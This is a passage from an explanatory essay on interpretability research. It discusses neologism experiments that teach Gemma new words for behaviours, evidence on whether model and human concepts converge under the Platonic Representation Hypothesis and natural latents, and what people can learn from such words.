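Here x is the result with the description, "base" is the model's usual behaviour, and "training" is the average across the preferred examples. Those examples averaged 1.2 sentences, so "lack" scores (15.8 − 42.9) / (1.2 − 42.9), or 65%.

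Hewitt and colleagues tested seven concepts this way. To get longer descriptions, they asked Gemma 12 questions about each word and had Gemini-2.5-Flash condense the answers into one instruction.

| Concept | New word | Long description | First synonym | Best synonym |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Long answers | 36% | 39% | −1% | 24% |
| Short answers | 105% | 110% | 36% | 58% |
| Single sentence | 98% | 98% | 86% | 86% |
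| Frequent use of "like" | 103% | 32% | 2% | 5% |
| Flattery | 103% | 100% | 17% | 33% |
| Refusal | 95% | 76% | 23% | 44% |
| Wrong answers | 103% | 127% | 13% | 24% |
| Average | 92% | 83% | 25% | 39% |

Gemma could describe these words even though its training contained only examples of the behaviour and no descriptions of it. In one description of the word for wrong answers, it called such answers "a digital shrug".

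The synonyms are weaker evidence of a private vocabulary. The words for long, short and single-sentence answers started as copies of "accurate", and the other four as copies of "single". Gemma's synonyms for the "short" word included "exact", "precise" and "accurate" itself, and those for the "like" word included "solitary", "lone" and "single". Some synonyms may therefore reflect the starting word rather than what training changed. Retraining each word from several starting points would show which synonyms persist.

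"Lack" also makes some sense to people, since a person asked for a "lack answer" might guess that something should be missing. Not every odd noun had the same effect. "Record", another synonym Gemma gave for a single-sentence word, left the length almost unchanged at 42.8 sentences.

A description can also pass the substitution test for the wrong reason. The training examples for wrong answers contained factual errors and other serious flaws. Gemini's condensed instruction was to write random words, strings of characters and incomplete sentences. It scored 127% because gibberish is also a wrong answer, but a reader of the instruction would not expect confident factual errors. The test measures only one property, so it should also compare the responses in other respects.

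Gemini may also have contributed to the descriptions. Its input included answers that Gemma generated with the new word in the prompt, so it could have described patterns in those answers. Hewitt and colleagues suspect this happened with "like", because the word appeared often in Gemma's answers.

Hewitt's summary, *Discussing Learned Concepts with Language Models*, acknowledges that nobody has worked out when self-verbalization succeeds. Success may be less likely for concepts that depend less on particular words. All seven concepts in the table already have short English names, so the test doesn't show whether Gemma could describe a concept without such a name.

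Another concept in the follow-up comes closer to having no name. Hewitt and colleagues trained a word for responses that a stronger Gemini model would consider more probable than a reference response. The word succeeded 67% of the time, compared with 28% when they put five examples in the prompt instead. Brevity explains part of this, as 63% of the responses were also short. When the prompt also asked for more numbers, only 4% were short and the success rate fell to 24%. That was still higher than the 10% success rate when the prompt asked only for more numbers, so the word seems to convey something besides brevity that nobody has described in English.

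### Is ordinary English enough?

Natural language autoencoders already describe activations in paragraphs, so a concept may not need a word of its own. If people do need a new word, somebody can define it using existing ones, and the definition will explain the concept.

The follow-up's results support this view better than its averages suggest. Long descriptions equalled or beat the new words on four of the seven concepts. Excluding the concept "like", the descriptions averaged 92% and the new words 90%. The descriptions failed on "like" even though English can express that concept, since the prompt that produced the training examples simply asked for the word as often as possible.

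Park and colleagues compared each new word with the English instruction that had produced its training examples. The new word for short answers scored 95.5%, against 94.8% for the instruction, but the new word for answers suitable for children scored 69.2%, against 85.7%. When they used both new words in one prompt, the score for the children's word fell to 23.4%, although combining with other words is supposed to be one of the advantages of a neologism. Hewitt and colleagues had better results with pairs of words after training on more varied prompts, averaging 76% instead of 52%.

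Examples in the prompt can also replace a trained embedding. With ten examples, Gemma averaged only 46% on five concepts, but Gemini-2.5-Flash reached 96%. A capable model may therefore not need a new embedding or a definition.

Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim accept that a description may exist for any concept, but they object that it could be long and cumbersome. If people had to describe a house every time they mentioned one, conversation would be slow, and they could not form words such as "houseboat" and "courthouse". The Korean word "jeong", for an affection that develops only over time, loses much of its meaning when translated as "affection".

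This is a good argument that new words are convenient, but it does not support the stronger claim in the paper's title. If a long description is accurate, people can understand the concept using existing vocabulary. New words would be essential only for concepts that no such description can convey. Some chess concepts may be like this, but the neologism experiments have not yet produced a clear case.

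### Will models and people converge?

New words would also matter less if capable systems came to have the same concepts anyway. Huh, Cheung and colleagues (2024) argue in *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* that neural networks are converging on a shared statistical model of reality. They suggest three causes: fewer representations work for many tasks than for a few, larger models are more likely to find the best representation, and training favours simple solutions.

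Their main measure asks whether two models treat the same examples as similar:

alignment = (1/n) Σᵢ |N_A(i) ∩ N_B(i)| / k

N_A(i) and N_B(i) are the k examples closest to example i in models A and B, and n is the number of examples. Suppose k is 4. An image model places a photograph of a dolphin near those of a whale, a seal, a shark and a submarine. A language model places the photograph's caption near those for the whale, the seal, an aquarium and a fishing boat. The two models share two of four neighbours, so the score for this example is 0.5.

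Among 78 vision models, those that could do more tasks were more similar to one another. Better language models also aligned more closely with vision models, even though they had learned only from text. The similarities between colours in a language model resemble those in human perception.

However, the alignment between language and vision reached only 0.16 out of 1. Huh and colleagues leave open whether the remaining gap is noise or a real difference. Part of it may come from captions that leave things out, since more detailed captions raised the score.

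*Testing the natural abstraction hypothesis* (Wentworth, 2021) proposes that most high-level human concepts are "natural". Only a small summary of a system's details matters far away from that system, and the post predicts that many kinds of mind will learn to use roughly the same summaries.

Wentworth and Lorell (2025), in *Natural Latents*, prove when such a match is guaranteed. Suppose two agents make the same predictions about two observations, X₁ and X₂, but explain them with different hidden variables. One agent's variable Λ is a natural latent if it satisfies two conditions:

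P(X₁, X₂ | Λ) = P(X₁ | Λ) P(X₂ | Λ)

H(Λ | X₁) = H(Λ | X₂) = 0

The first condition means that Λ accounts for everything the observations have in common. The second means that either observation alone is enough to work out Λ, because H measures the remaining uncertainty. The temperature of a gas at equilibrium approximately meets both conditions for two separate regions. Either region is enough to work out the temperature, and once it is known, the details of one region give no further information about the other.

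If Λ is a natural latent, then whatever variables the other agent uses must contain enough information to compute it. Without further assumptions, this is guaranteed only for natural latents. If the theorem's conditions hold only approximately, its conclusion still holds approximately.

This is a strong result, but it requires both agents to make the same predictions, and new words would matter most for superhuman systems, whose predictions are better than ours. Natural latents also don't always exist. And the theorem proves only that a translation exists, not that it is short enough for a person to use.

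Wentworth and Lorell also argue from experience that concepts mostly converge. Babies learn words from a few examples, so they must already divide the world much as adults do. Researchers also find many human-like concepts inside neural networks, though Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim suspect that confirmation bias affects this kind of evidence.

### The evidence in 2026

Larger models can look more alike for reasons unrelated to shared concepts, as Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, showed. Wider models score higher on several global measures even when their representations are unrelated. Deeper ones give researchers more pairs of layers from which to report the best match. To correct for both, Gröger, Wen and Brbić shuffled the examples, so that the dolphin photograph might be paired with a caption about a car, and found a threshold c that few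 shuffled scores exceeded. The calibrated score is

max((s − c) / (1 − c), 0)

where s is the original score. With invented numbers, a small model that scores 0.30 against a threshold of 0.10 gets 0.22, while a large one that scores 0.40 against a threshold of 0.30 gets 0.14. The larger model looked more aligned only before the correction.

After calibration, the trend towards convergence largely disappeared from global measures, which compare the whole arrangement of examples. The models still matched in which examples were neighbours, but not in the distances between them.

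*What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (You, Jang and colleagues, 2026) objected that the global measures also depended on distances, so the comparison mixed two questions. The study linked all the examples in each model into a single network with the smallest possible total length, then checked how many links two models shared. This global measure ignores the exact distances, but still generally rose with model capacity after calibration. Agreement weakened as the study required the distances to match more closely. *From Plato to Aristotle* (Shi, Han and colleagues, 2026) adds that calibrating the best match across layers can itself remove a trend, so it treats global convergence as an open question.

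Researchers also disagree about what any convergence means. *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* (2026) calls the evidence for it "overwhelming" but finds no consensus on what models are converging to. *Convergence Without Understanding* (2026) studied language models with 1.5 to 72 billion parameters and found that they converge mainly in how they process inputs and less in how they reason. On one measure, untrained models were more similar to one another (0.864) than trained ones (0.612), which suggests that shared architecture explains part of the resemblance. *Convergent Abstraction Hypothesis* compares convergence between models to that of sharks and dolphins, which evolved similar shapes under similar pressures. Such convergence is real but could fail under different training.

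Agreement about which concepts are similar is encouraging, but a shared vocabulary also requires agreement about what each word covers. Two people can agree that dolphins are like porpoises and still disagree about whether dolphins are fish. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) objects more generally that similar structure doesn't establish that two models represent the same thing. Most of these studies also compare models with each other, so they provide little direct evidence about human concepts.

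Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim dispute the convergence argument and say the gap between human and machine concepts will not close. They point out that one meaningless word in a prompt can drastically change a model's response, and people can't explain why. This shows that models differ from people, but the behaviour could be an accident of training with no useful concept behind it. Hewitt and colleagues also expect superhuman systems to widen the gap, and cite AlphaGo and AlphaFold, which predicts protein structures. These examples are weaker evidence than they seem, because both systems are specialised. Huh and colleagues limit their convergence hypothesis to systems that perform well on many tasks, and accept that specialised ones may not converge.

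The position paper's case would be stronger with a general-purpose model that outperforms people by using a concept they can't describe. Huh and colleagues also concede that developers often try to make AI resemble human thinking. Some convergence may therefore reflect the developers' choices.

### What a person learns from a new word

Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim recognise that referring to a concept isn't the same as understanding it. They count a word as successful if people can use it to communicate something useful to the model. For example, if good_M matched the human idea of a good answer except that it favoured long ones, a user could ask for good_M answers and add "make them short". But the user would first have to know that length was the difference, which they couldn't learn from the word itself.

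*Automated interp Research Agenda* (2026) sets a more demanding standard, using the example of a family doctor who receives a prediction from a medical model. A good explanation describes what happened inside the model in medical terms and helps the doctor notice a mistake. Learning only that a patient's record was "highly ~foo" would not help the doctor judge the prediction, even if adding "~foo" to a prompt reliably changed the model's answers.

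The training method also doesn't show that the model uses the concept when the word is absent. It finds an embedding that produces a certain behaviour, which people define by choosing examples. If the preferred responses are both more accurate and more polite than the rejected ones, the word may stand for accuracy, politeness or a mixture of the two.

Prompting can still teach a person something, because people learn many words from use instead of definitions. When Park and colleagues asked for "~kidmode", "not ~kidmode" and "anti-~kidmode" answers, the responses became steadily more technical. Someone who didn't know the word could have worked out its meaning by comparing them.

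The neologism experiments measured what models do with a word, not whether people learn it. Researchers could test that with the method used for the retina patterns. One group would study responses correctly labelled as coming from prompts with or without the word, and a control group would study responses with shuffled labels. If people who had studied the correct labels still couldn't recognise new responses to the word, the word would be a way to control the model but not an explanation of it.
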